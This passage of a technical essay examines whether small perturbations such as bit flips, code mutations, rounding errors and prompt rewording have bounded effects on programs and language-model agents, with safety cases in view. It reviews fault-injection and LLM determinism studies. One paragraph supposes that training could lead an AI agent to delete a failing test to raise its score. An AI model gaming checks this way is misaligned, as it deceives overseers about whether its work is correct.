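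For a safety case, we can repair the argument by using harm as the value. Suppose some contents of an n-bit memory cause no harm and others cause harm H. Changing harmless contents into harmful ones takes at most n bit flips, so at least one of those flips must raise the harm by H/n or more. This result is weak if the memory is large and the harm comes in degrees. For a one-megabyte file and a possible loss of £1 million, it shows only that some flip raises the loss by at least 12.5 pence. But if the harm is all or nothing, as when a database either survives or is lost, a single flip on the path must cause all of it. This version of the argument makes no assumption about how compactly the memory stores its data.

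### What Dijkstra's critics replied

The talk had already drawn public criticism before Dijkstra wrote his proof. Denning, the editor of *Communications of the ACM*, printed the talk with replies from seven colleagues in *Teaching Computing Science* (1989). Most discussed how to teach programming, but several also questioned whether computers are unusually sensitive.

David Parnas, a software engineer, pointed out that older technologies can be sensitive too. Near a resonance, a small change in frequency can greatly increase a structure's vibration, and the structure may collapse. This is a fair correction to Dijkstra's picture of pencils and violins. But a damped structure has a finite gain that engineers can calculate and reduce by adding damping, whereas a program that jumps from one branch to another has no slope to reduce.

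Richard Hamming, after whom Hamming distance is named, replied that ordinary language is just as vulnerable to a single error. An instruction that loses the word "not" is one example. Readers often catch such a mistake because the sentence no longer fits its context, but a processor executes whatever instruction it receives.

William Scherlis, an advocate of formal methods, accepted that software is discontinuous in principle, but argued that the designers of large systems deliberately aim for "coarse continuity", so that a small investment brings a small improvement. His examples were the operating system UNIX and the text editor GNU Emacs. He admitted that keeping up this appearance can require drastically redesigning an underlying component. His reply is the most useful for safety because it treats continuity as something designers can build in at a chosen level. But he was discussing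 changes that programmers make on purpose, so his argument doesn't bound the effect of a stray bit or a hostile input.

Terry Winograd, an early AI researcher, observed that a huge number of complex programs do work. That is compatible with Dijkstra's claim, since a program can run well for years even if changing one bit would make it fail. In his closing reply, Dijkstra defended formal mathematics and did not return to the metric.

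### Why redundancy does not make effects small

Dijkstra remarked parenthetically in his talk that redundancy and error correction do not essentially change the picture. He gave no reasons, but a simple error-correcting code shows why he was largely right. The code stores three copies of every bit and reads them by majority vote, so if one flip turns 000 into 001, the computer still reads 0 and can restore the third copy.

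Asarin and Collins, in *Noisy Turing Machines*, analyse this method for a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Suppose that noise has a one-in-a-million chance of changing each symbol at each step, and that a computation uses 1,000 cells for 1,000 steps. Without protection, we would expect about one error. With three copies, the vote fails only if noise changes two copies of the same cell before the machine corrects the first, and the chance of this happening anywhere on the tape is at most about 0.3%.

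The code makes errors rarer, but an error that gets through does as much damage as before. Two flips turn 000 into 011, which the computer reads as 1 and "corrects" to 111. A single flip can still change the result, since the computer reads 001 as 0 and 011 as 1. The code also doesn't protect against mistakes in the data itself. If an AI agent issues the wrong command, the memory will store three copies of it.

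### Edit distance on text and code

For text, the natural counterpart of Hamming distance is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. On a Unix system, the command `rm *.log` deletes the files in a folder whose names end in ".log". Inserting one space, an edit distance of 1, gives `rm * .log`, which deletes every ordinary file in the folder and then tries to delete a file called ".log". But renaming a variable throughout a large program can take thousands of edits without changing what the program does.

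Edit distance is a proper metric, but like Hamming distance it comes in whole numbers and single steps link all the texts, so only constant maps contract in it. Consider a tool that tidies the layout of code. It removes many differences between programs, but two programs that differ in one digit still differ in that digit afterwards. (Useful programs can be Lipschitz, as sorting a list of numbers is, but with a factor of at least 1.)

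A fixed weight can't measure how dangerous an edit is, because the danger depends on where the edit occurs. If a space after an asterisk counts as 1,000, it counts as 1,000 even inside a comment, where it is harmless. Comparing the grammatical structure of programs instead of their characters removes differences in layout, but a change from "<" to "<=" is still a single edit, whether it moves a label on the screen or lets a stranger past a security check. To be right every time, the weights would have to reflect what the programs do, and no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

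Another option is to ignore the text and measure the share of inputs on which two programs give different outputs. Suppose two login programs are identical except that one also accepts a secret 64-bit password. Their outputs differ on one input in about 18 billion billion. This share would be a good measure of risk if the inputs were random, but an attacker who knows the password will type it.

### Networks without loops

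Some distances do allow discrete systems to contract. François Robert devised one for the networks in his theorem, which always reach a single fixed point if their arrows form no loop. His distance compares two states component by component, listing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree. The entries add up to the Hamming distance, but the list also shows where the states differ. Since it is a list and not a single number, it is not strictly a metric.

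To see when this distance shrinks, let B be a table with a 1 in row i and column j if component j can affect the next value of component i, and a 0 otherwise. A component can differ after one step only if a component that can affect it differed before the step. The new list is therefore at most B times the old one, counting 1 + 1 as 1. After k steps, the list is at most Bᵏ times the original.

An entry of Bᵏ is 1 exactly when a path of k arrows leads from one component to the other. If a network of n components has no loops, a path has at most n − 1 arrows, so Bⁿ is zero and the map is constant after n steps, in line with the theorem. If there is a loop, no power of B is zero, and Robert's distance gives no contraction.

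A spreadsheet without circular references is a network of this kind. Suppose cell A contains the constant 3, B computes 2A, C computes B + 1, and D shows "pay" if C is 7 and "hold" otherwise. If a fault puts wrong values into B, C and D, three rounds of recalculation restore the right ones, even if all the cells update at once. But if someone changes A from 3 to 4, D switches from "pay" to "hold", and the contraction does not limit this change. We treated A as a fixed part of the map. If we instead treat it as a component that keeps its own value, it has an arrow to itself, so the network has a loop.

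Robert proved his theorem in 1980, according to *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks* (2013). He also proved that two-valued networks without loops converge when the components update one at a time, in any order, as long as every component keeps being updated. This result is useful for distributed software, whose parts rarely update at the same time.

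Some networks with loops also forget their starting state. Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas (2020), in *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network*, study networks that may have loops, but none in which a change reinforces itself on its way round. They prove that if such a network has a fixed point, it reaches it from every start within n steps. One of their examples has three components:

- Component 1 always becomes 1.
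- Component 2 becomes 1 only if component 1 is 0 and component 3 is 1.
- Component 3 becomes 1 only if component 1 is 1 and component 2 is 0.

Components 2 and 3 affect each other, so the network does not contract in Robert's distance. But component 1 is 1 after the first step, which forces component 2 to 0 at the second step and component 3 to 1 at the third. Every starting state therefore leads to the same final state, and any network for which this is true contracts in the merging-time metric.

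*Local negative circuits and fixed points in Boolean networks* (2009) describes another extension, proved by Shih and Dong, which considers the influences at each state separately. If no state's influences form a loop, the network has exactly one fixed point, even if combining influences from different states would form a loop. The theorem does not guarantee that every run reaches that point.

### Random updates

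When updates are random, Hamming distance can shrink by a fraction of a bit on average. Suppose each step picks one of 100 bits at random and sets it by a coin toss. Two copies start with different contents and use the same picks and tosses. If they differ in k bits, a step picks one of those with probability k/100, and the toss then makes that bit equal in both copies. Each step therefore multiplies the expected distance by 0.99. If all 100 bits differ at first, we expect 0.66 differing bits after 500 steps and about 0.004 after 1,000.

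Mathematicians call such a joint run of two random processes a coupling. *From Coupling to Spectral Independence and Blackbox Comparison with the Down-Up Walk* (2021) defines a process as contracting if every pair of states has a coupling under which the expected distance falls by a fixed factor. With 100 bits there are too many pairs to check, but Bubley and Dyer showed in 1997 that checking neighbouring states, which differ in one place, is enough. *On Approximating the Potts Model with Contracting Glauber Dynamics* (2024) calls their method, path coupling, a fundamental tool for proving contraction. The method works because a chain of neighbours links any two states, and the triangle inequality lets us add up the expected distances along the chain.

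The method also covers bits that influence each other. Suppose that each of the 100 bits has four neighbours, and that changing one neighbour changes the probability of the bit's next value by at most D. Consider two copies that differ in a single bit. With probability 1/100, the update picks that bit and removes the difference. With probability 4/100, it picks a neighbour, where it creates a second difference with probability at most D. The expected distance is then at most

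1 − (1 − 4D)/100.

If D is 0.1, this is 0.994, so the system contracts. If D is 0.3, it is 1.002, and the argument doesn't show whether the system contracts. The requirement that the influences on a bit add up to less than 1 is a form of Dobrushin's condition and closely resembles the small-gain condition. *On large girth regular graphs and random processes on trees* (2014) proves contraction under the same requirement for infinite tree-shaped networks, where each component has d neighbours and each neighbour's influence is below 1/d.

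Contraction again means forgetting. In the coin-tossing example, the memory ends up with 100 random bits that contain no trace of the original data. Physicists and statisticians use such processes to draw random samples, but the same process would destroy a file. When the influences are strong, a system may have several equilibria, like a magnet that can point in either of two directions, which lets it store a bit. *Matrix norms and rapid mixing for spin systems* notes that fast convergence often coincides with having one equilibrium instead of many.

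The expected distance also gives no bound on the worst case. Suppose one of the 100 bits is a flag that allows a program to delete a database, and the two copies start with different flags. There is a 0.66% chance that 500 random picks all miss the flag and leave the flags different. The updates reduce the probability of this difference without reducing its size. Someone who could choose which bits to update could avoid the flag forever. A weighted Hamming distance, such as the one in *Algorithmic Decorrelation and Planted Clique in Dependent Random Graphs* (2023), can make the flag count for more than the other bits. The flag's contribution to the expected distance is then a small probability times a larger weight.

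### Distance by first difference

Mathematicians often use the Cantor metric for infinite sequences. The distance between two different sequences is 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of places before their first difference.

We can apply this metric to logs of an agent's actions. If two logs first differ at step 1,001, they are only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ apart, even if one agent deletes a database at that step. If they differ in their first action, they are 1 apart, the greatest possible distance, even if the only difference is a spelling mistake in a comment.

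Contraction in this metric is easy to get. Suppose a rule fixes each of the agent's actions from the actions before it. Let F be the map that replaces each entry in a log with what the agent would have done after the entries before it. If two logs agree for the first k steps, their images agree for the first k + 1, so F at least halves every distance. (This does not contradict the proofs about finite machines, because F acts on the infinite set of endless logs.) By Banach's theorem, F has exactly one fixed point, which is the log the agent actually produces, but it was already clear from the rule that the agent has only one possible log. F is a contraction whether or not that log contains a deletion.

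The metric is of little use for safety because unsafe logs can be arbitrarily close to any safe log. If a log matches a safe one for a million steps and then records the deletion of the database, it is unsafe, but its distance from the safe log is only 2^(−1,000,000). A proof that the real log is within 0.001 of the model's log shows only that their first ten actions agree.

### Turing machines under small perturbations

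A version of Cantor's metric does indicate when a change can start to matter. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, apply it to the tape of a Turing machine, counting cells outwards from the head, the part that reads and writes. The head moves at most one cell per step, so a difference k cells away is still at least k − 1 cells away after one step. The distance between the two tapes in this metric therefore at most doubles, which makes every Turing machine Lipschitz. A change 1,000 cells away cannot affect the machine's behaviour until the head reaches it, but after that there is no limit on its effect.

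Asarin and Bouajjani let an adversary rewrite the tape before every step, except within n cells of the head. These changes can make the machine accept an input that it would not accept on its own. They call a machine robust if, for every such input, some n is large enough to prevent this.

They prove that for any robust machine, an algorithm can determine which inputs the machine accepts. This is impossible for Turing machines in general, because no algorithm can determine for every machine and input whether the machine will ever stop.

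The proof uses the fact that everything outside the window is arbitrary, so only the window's contents and the machine's control state matter. If the tape symbols are 0, 1 and blank, and n is 10, the window has 3²¹ possible contents, or about 10 billion. A computer can in principle list them all for each control state and check whether any sequence of moves leads to acceptance. To decide whether the machine accepts an input, we run it on that input and, in parallel, make this check for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The run eventually shows acceptance if the machine accepts, and otherwise robustness guarantees that the check rules out acceptance at some n.

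If a machine is not robust, the adversary can change which inputs it accepts. Take a machine M that keeps using more tape on any input it does not accept. Build a second machine that moves in the same way but rejects when M accepts, and accepts only when it reads a special symbol, #. If M runs forever, the second machine's head travels arbitrarily far from its starting point. However large the window is, the adversary can write # outside it, and the head will eventually reach it. Under arbitrarily small perturbations, the second machine therefore accepts exactly the inputs that M does not accept.

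Robustness in this sense does not make a program safe. A machine that stops on every input is robust, because it uses only finitely many cells on each input and a large enough window covers them all. A program that deletes a database whenever one particular bit is 1 can therefore be robust.

Robustness does restrict the range of problems that a machine can solve. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, worked out how the restriction depends on the size of the window. If the window grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, robust machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

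Blanc and Bournez extend the results to systems whose states are real numbers, where an adversary can shift the state slightly at every step. They also explain a problem with using such a system to simulate a Turing machine: if infinitely many tape contents are encoded as points in a bounded range, some of the points must be arbitrarily close together, however different the contents are. For example, if the symbols on the tape are the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, changing the thousandth symbol moves the number by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Encoding the contents as whole numbers would keep them at least 1 apart, but the numbers would have no upper limit.

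Verification can be extremely slow even for robust systems. In *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Blanc (2026) considers systems that tolerate errors of size 2⁻ᵖ, where p grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. She proves that, under some further assumptions, deciding whether such a system can get from one state to another is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Every known method for the hardest PSPACE problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

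Other kinds of perturbation lead to different results. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), certain differential equations can simulate Turing machines robustly if their state space is unbounded. Asarin and Collins found that random noise can make a machine more powerful, in a limited sense. Their machine runs a given program on a three-copy memory while a timer moves along a blank tape until it reaches a cell that noise has changed. If noise affects each cell with probability ε at each step, the timer runs for roughly 1/√ε steps. The machine outputs "stops" if the program stops before the timer does, and "runs forever" otherwise.

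As ε approaches 0, the timer runs for longer, and the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 for every program. No ordinary Turing machine can solve this problem. But at any fixed noise level, the timer may end before a program would have stopped, and nobody can tell from the answer whether the noise was low enough.

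## Experiments that perturb programs: how far a small change spreads

Dijkstra claimed that changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, but he did not say how often it does. Researchers have studied this by making one small change at a time, running the program and counting how often the result is still correct. They have changed program code, the values a program computes while it runs, and the bits in the hardware. In all three cases, a large share of the changes did no visible damage.

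### Random edits to code

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues tested 22 programs with a total of more than 150,000 lines of C code. Fourteen were ordinary software, such as the search tool grep and the web server lighttpd, four were standard benchmark programs, and four were sorting programs. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled version. The researchers made at least 200 variants of each program with each type of edit and ran them on the program's tests. They define a program's mutational robustness as the share of its variants that still compile and pass every test.

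On average, 36.8% of the variants passed the tests, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. These figures exclude easy passes because the edits affected only code that the tests run, and because variants that compiled to the same machine code counted only once.

The tests could still have missed some of the damage. The four sorting programs had tests that ran every line, and 26.7% of their variants passed, compared with 43.7% for the ordinary software, whose tests ran only about 38% of the statements on average. Schulte and colleagues read 35 passing variants of one sorting program and judged them all correct. Twelve differed from the original only in the spacing of their output, and ten changed internal values that had no effect on the result. So some of the robustness is real. But when the researchers replaced this program's tests with one that checked only whether it compiled and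 ran without crashing, 84.8% of the variants passed, about three times as many as before.

This matters for safety because tests mostly check that a program does its job, and less often that it never does something forbidden. If no test uses a wrong password, an edit that deletes the password check counts as harmless. Another experiment by Schulte and colleagues shows that variants can pass every test and still differ in behaviour the tests don't cover. They planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 passing variants of each program, without using any test that would reveal the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired a bug. They present this as a benefit, but a change in untested behaviour can just as well make a program worse.

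Later work disagrees about what the surviving variants mean. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) agrees with Schulte and colleagues that robustness is an inherent property of software. *Software Entropy* (2026) treats many surviving variants as a sign that a program's tests are too permissive, though both explanations can hold for the same program.

### Wrong values in a running program

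An edit to the code lasts for the whole run. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) made a smaller change, altering one value once while the program was running. In one experiment they added 1 to an integer, and in another they flipped a true/false value. They repeated this for every suitable place in the code and every time the program reached that place, using a fixed set of inputs.

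Danglot and colleagues perturbed ten Java programs of between 42 and 568 lines each, over 2,917,701 runs. The check on the output was strict; a sorted list, for example, had to match the correct list exactly. Even so, 67.76% of the runs gave a correct result. They call this correctness attraction, by analogy with a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push.

The overall figure hides large differences between programs:

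| Program | Correct after adding 1 | Correct after switching true/false |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection in images | 94% | 72% |
| Finding roots of polynomials | 90% | 84% |
| Sorting (quicksort) | 77% | 47% |
| Compression | 76% | 0.8% |
| Linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| MD5 (a hash function) | 29% | 1% |
| Average of all ten programs | 66% | 37% |

Places within a program differ just as much in how often a change causes a failure. Quicksort uses a whole number in 41 places. Adding 1 never caused a failure at 19 of them and always did at three.

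Danglot and colleagues examined the most tolerant places by hand to find out why they were tolerant. Quicksort splits a list around one of its items, and any item will do, so choosing a different one does no harm. The root-finding program repeatedly improves its answer until it is accurate enough, so a disturbance usually just delays the end. This is close to the contraction in the water tank. Other places tolerate an error in only one direction. Adding 1 to the size of a table in the Sudoku solver created an extra row that the program never used, but subtracting 1 made it fail every time.

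Some of the tolerance came from the choice of inputs. Ending one loop in MD5 early did no damage for a text of 100 characters but gave a wrong result for one of 10,000. In the compression program, making a table one entry too short caused failures only for texts containing ÿ, the missing entry. Danglot and colleagues warn that their percentages may therefore be too high. The table fault would hardly ever matter for random English text, but anyone who can choose the text can trigger it by including a ÿ.

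They also report an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who forced programs to take the wrong branch at 1,000 decision points, once per run. In about half the cases, this did not affect the program's behaviour.

### Flipped bits in hardware

*FastFlip* (2024) describes a similar procedure that engineers use to study hardware faults. They record every instruction that a program executes on a given input, flip one bit at one point in that record, and let the program finish. If the output is unchanged, the error is masked. Otherwise the program may crash, run too long or produce obviously wrong output, and restarting it from a saved state can often correct these failures. The most troublesome outcome is silent data corruption, in which the output is wrong but there is no sign of an error.

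A later operation can mask a bit flip by ignoring that bit. *BEC* (2024) gives an example in which a logical AND discards some of a number's bits. Suppose a program tests whether a 32-bit integer is odd. The result depends only on the last bit, so flipping that bit always reverses the answer and flipping any of the other 31 has no effect.

According to Danglot and colleagues, Li and Yeung flipped bits in six multimedia and AI programs and found that most runs still produced output acceptable to the user. Acceptability is a weaker standard than correctness, since viewers will accept a film with one wrong pixel. Banking software has to meet the stricter standard because even one wrong digit in a balance is unacceptable.

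A large program has too many possible bit flips to test them all, so most studies test a random sample, which may not resemble real faults. *Hardware Versus Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs* (2019) compared simulated random flips with the pattern of errors in memory chips running at reduced voltage. The simulation accurately estimated how many errors the programs masked. But for three benchmark programs it got the effects of the unmasked errors wrong, because the real faults seldom hit the addresses where those programs stored pointers, which are values that give the location of data in memory.

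### How computation loses a disturbance

Petke, Clark and Langdon (2021), in *Software Robustness*, propose a common explanation for these results. A disturbance can vanish only if the code that runs after it loses information, and the more information that code loses, the more likely the disturbance is to vanish. Information loss is necessary because a disturbance vanishes only when some later step merges the disturbed state with the undisturbed one, as happens in a finite machine that contracts.

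Comparisons are a common way to lose information. Suppose a program reads a temperature between 0 and 255, stored in eight bits, and shuts a machine down if the reading is 90 or more. The comparison turns eight bits into a single yes or no. If the reading is 62, flipping one bit gives one of these values:

- 30, 46, 54, 58, 60 or 63, which are all below 90, so the machine keeps running as it should.
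- 126 or 190, which shut the machine down by mistake.

Six of the eight bit flips leave the decision unchanged, but for a reading of 89, only four do. Over all 256 readings and all eight flips, 83% leave the decision unchanged and 17% reverse it. The comparison removes most errors completely and turns the rest into the largest error a yes-or-no answer can have, instead of making each error smaller.

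Ordinary arithmetic loses information too. If a program adds 99 and 1 and keeps only the answer, the 100 could also have come from 98 and 2. Rounding loses more. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1,000,000 + 0.01 gives exactly 1,000,000, so an error of 0.01 disappears.

Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, tested how far an error travels through arithmetic formulas. They generated ten random formulas, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications, and replaced one randomly chosen part of each. They evaluated the original and changed formulas for 1,001 values between −1 and 1. In nine of the ten, the change did not affect the final result for any value. In one of these nine, the change initially made a difference of about 1, but the difference was gone after 113 operations. In the remaining formula, the change was 47 operations from the end, closer than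 in any of the others, and the final result differed slightly for 26 values.

The constants in these formulas also lay between −1 and 1, so multiplying by them shrank an error until rounding removed it. The error contracted and the disturbed and original runs then matched exactly, though multiplying by larger numbers could magnify an error instead. Integer programs don't round in this way, but they can also lose disturbances. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) shows a Fibonacci program in which adding 1 to a value has no effect beyond the next function.

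The effect also appears in software written by people. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* tested edits to an image-processing program written in C, and more than 53% of the edited versions compiled and gave identical output. Excluding errors the program itself detected, almost no edit more than 30 nested function calls deep affected the output, even when it changed intermediate data.

### Evidence for and against the information-loss theory

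If the theory is right, a measure of information loss should predict where errors vanish. Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014) tested this on 20 programs in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*. Clark reports that they used 7,140,000 test cases and compared a ranking by estimated information loss with a ranking by how often errors vanished. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.699 when they measured the loss for single statements and 0.956 when they measured it for whole paths through a program.

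Bugs made by programmers may behave differently from artificial errors. Two earlier studies, which used 12 and 38 real faults, suggested that a fair proportion of faults produce errors that vanish. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) used 395 real faults from six large Java projects, and its results differed markedly from theirs. One possible reason is that a collection of known bugs leaves out most of those whose effects nobody noticed. The 2020 results also differed between small units of code and whole systems.

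Losing information also does not by itself make a program robust. MD5 reduces a text of any length to 128 bits, so it discards most of a long text. But it mixes the bits so thoroughly that changing one letter almost certainly changes the result. When Danglot and colleagues added 1 to values in ten programs, MD5 had the lowest score.

An error may also vanish from one output and survive in another. If the temperature program also logs its reading, the comparison keeps the wrong number from affecting the shutdown decision, but the number stays in the log, where another program may read it a month later.

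Errors from a smaller edit to a program do not necessarily spread less far. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares small edits made by fixed rules with broader ones written by language models in OpenStack, a collection of programs for running cloud services. Errors from the broader edits more often either stayed within one component or stopped the whole system. The small edits more often let the system keep running while their errors spread to another component, since a program that has not crashed can pass its errors on.

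### A small average with no useful bound

These experiments refute the claim that every small change breaks a program. Danglot and colleagues see their results as evidence against Dijkstra, and conclude that correctness is more often a stable equilibrium than an unstable one. But Dijkstra claimed that changing a single bit can have drastic effects, which is consistent with the failure of about a third of their runs. A contraction argument needs a limit on the effect of every small change, not just on the average effect.

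Danglot and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short function that counts down from a starting number to 1, divides each number by 4 and rounds down. It then combines the results in binary, so that a digit of the output is 1 if it was 1 in any of them. Once in each run, they added 1 to one of the countdown numbers. After the first step, this only repeats a number that the function has already used, and later numbers supply any digit that the replaced number would have added, so the output is always correct. At the first step, the added 1 introduces a new binary digit when the starting number is 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. For 63, the output is 31 instead of 15.

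They ran all the cases in the first row of this table and found five failures. The other figures follow from the pattern.

| Starting numbers | Runs | Wrong outputs | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 4,950 | 5 | 0.006 | 16 |
| 1 to 999 | 499,500 | 8 | 0.0005 | 128 |
| 1 to 999,999 | about 500 billion | 18 | 0.0000005 | 131,072 |

The disturbance always raises one number by 1. As the range of starting numbers grows, the average error falls towards zero while the largest error keeps rising.

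Random testing would probably miss these failures. It can put an upper bound on how common harmful changes are, but not on how bad they are. Suppose 3,000 random bit flips in a computer's memory are all harmless. We can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one flip in 1,000 is harmful. One gigabyte of memory has eight billion bits, so almost eight million of the possible flips could still be harmful.

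When faults are random, a low rate of serious damage can be good enough. If cosmic rays flip one bit a month and one flip in 1,000 does serious damage, the expected wait is about 83 years, but an attacker who can choose the bit doesn't have to wait. In quicksort, adding 1 at a random point ruins about 23% of runs, but adding it at one place in the code ruined all 3,616 runs. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) treats deliberate bit flips as a realistic threat to hardware that controls which memory a program may use, because one or a few flips in the right place can give a program access to more memory.

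An optimizer can find rare changes without any intent to harm. If deleting a failing test raises an AI agent's score, training may lead the agent to delete it, even if a random edit would be very unlikely to do so. Schulte and colleagues showed how effective even a simple search can be by repeatedly editing a sorting program and keeping only variants that passed the tests. They ended up with working versions 250 edits away from the original. If each edit had an independent 26% chance of being harmless, about the rate for that program, ten random edits would all be harmless only about once in 700,000 attempts. The same search method can select for any property a program can test.

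Most fault experiments also make only one change per run. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of computation on encrypted data, describes a single flipped bit as the common assumption in reliability studies. This assumption is reasonable when faults are rare and independent, but experiments based on it reveal little about the effect of an attacker who makes two changes that are each harmless alone, such as flipping two of the three copies of a protected bit.

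## Experiments on language models: from a rounding error to a different action

An AI agent built on a language model acts by writing text, such as a command for a computer to run, and text cannot change by less than one character. The model computes that text using numbers that can change by small amounts, so a contraction argument seems more plausible for a neural network than for an ordinary program. But when the model turns those numbers into text, a small difference in them either disappears or produces a different word.

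### How a score becomes a word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. The network then reads the longer text and computes new scores for the next pick. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

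Suppose an agent is writing a command and only two tokens are in contention, "move" with a score of 2.000 and "delete" with 1.999. At temperature zero, the agent writes "move". If a rounding error lowers the first score by 0.0006 and raises the second by the same amount, "delete" leads by 0.0002 and the agent writes "delete" instead.

At a temperature T above zero, a token that leads the other by g has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). The same error then has these effects:

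| Temperature | Probability of "move" before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.025% | 49.995% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.995% | 11.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The slope of this formula is at most 1/(4T), so the probability is a Lipschitz function of the lead at any temperature above zero. The Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the temperature falls toward zero. At zero, the choice of token is a step function of the lead, like the thermostat's.

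A margin helps here, as it did with the water tank. If no score can be wrong by more than ε, an error cannot overturn a lead of more than 2ε. Many tokens have such a lead, but an agent writes so many tokens that even rare flips matter. If each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flipped, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one flip, and a text of 10,000 tokens almost certainly contains one. After the first flip, the network is reading a different text, so the disturbance has grown from 0.0006 to a whole token.

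### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the company Thinking Machines, includes an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of its additions. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busier. Thinking Machines found that the usual computation gives identical results whenever the batch is identical, although many engineers had blamed the differences on the unpredictable timing of parallel processors.

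A model with 235 billion parameters was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

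Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also varied the hardware. They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One model's answers diverged between settings on more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics test when it ran in a common 16-bit number format, but on only 2.2% when it ran in a 32-bit format.

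In one case, the top two tokens were "know", at 49.75%, and "have", at 43.91%. Under another setting, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. These probabilities imply that "know" went from leading by about 0.125 in score to trailing very slightly, so rounding can overturn leads far larger than the 0.001 in our example. For scores between 16 and 32, this 16-bit format can only represent multiples of 0.125. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens are often nearly tied in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

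Engineers can therefore remove this source of variation if they accept slower runs or higher memory use. But repeatability is a weaker property than incremental stability. A repeatable model gives the same output for the same input, but may give a very different output if one character of the input changes.

### Latent disturbances and sudden jumps

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied what a disturbance does before it changes a token. They added random noise of size 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, then generated text at temperature zero with and without the noise.

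Within a single pass through the network, the disturbance grew over the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last layers. Attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, stretched the disturbance, as did the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Normalization, which rescales the numbers between these operations, counteracted the stretching. In the middle layers, the effect was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original disturbance, except when the disturbance was so small that rounding hid the effect. A continuous theory can handle this kind of behaviour.

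When generating many tokens, however, both versions wrote the same words at first, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped. About 10% of the pairs did not follow this pattern.

Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as chaos, in which nearby runs separate exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is the rate of separation, and it is negative if the runs converge. They acknowledge that exponential curves generally fit their data poorly because the divergence comes in jumps, so they also counted the tokens before the first difference. That count seems more informative, because a negative exponent measured over the first hundred tokens would suggest a contracting system even though the two texts might separate at the next token. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists one exponent of this kind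 as not yet measured for language models.

The threshold can also hide a growing difference. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a small model that receives its own continuous output as input, without first picking a token. In one experiment the model's internal states were chaotic, but its most probable tokens repeated the same cycle of seven for all 2,000 steps.

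### Changes to the prompt and to the weights

Rewording a prompt is a larger disturbance than a rounding error, even if the meaning stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that measured the effect of rewording. One covered 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test cases, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Another found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. But *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites evidence that models become much less sensitive to the order of worked examples when the prompt contains hundreds of them.

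*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) explains such effects with a Taylor expansion, which estimates the change in a function's output from its slope and the change in its input. An estimate based on the slope alone is reliable only for small changes, and a finite vocabulary limits how small a change in wording can be.

In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers gave language models the same biological data and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Depending on the model, the overlap between the two lists ranged from almost all the genes to hardly any. Some models were highly sensitive to wording even though each prompt gave very stable lists when repeated, so repeatability is not enough to show that a model will respond similarly to a slightly different prompt.

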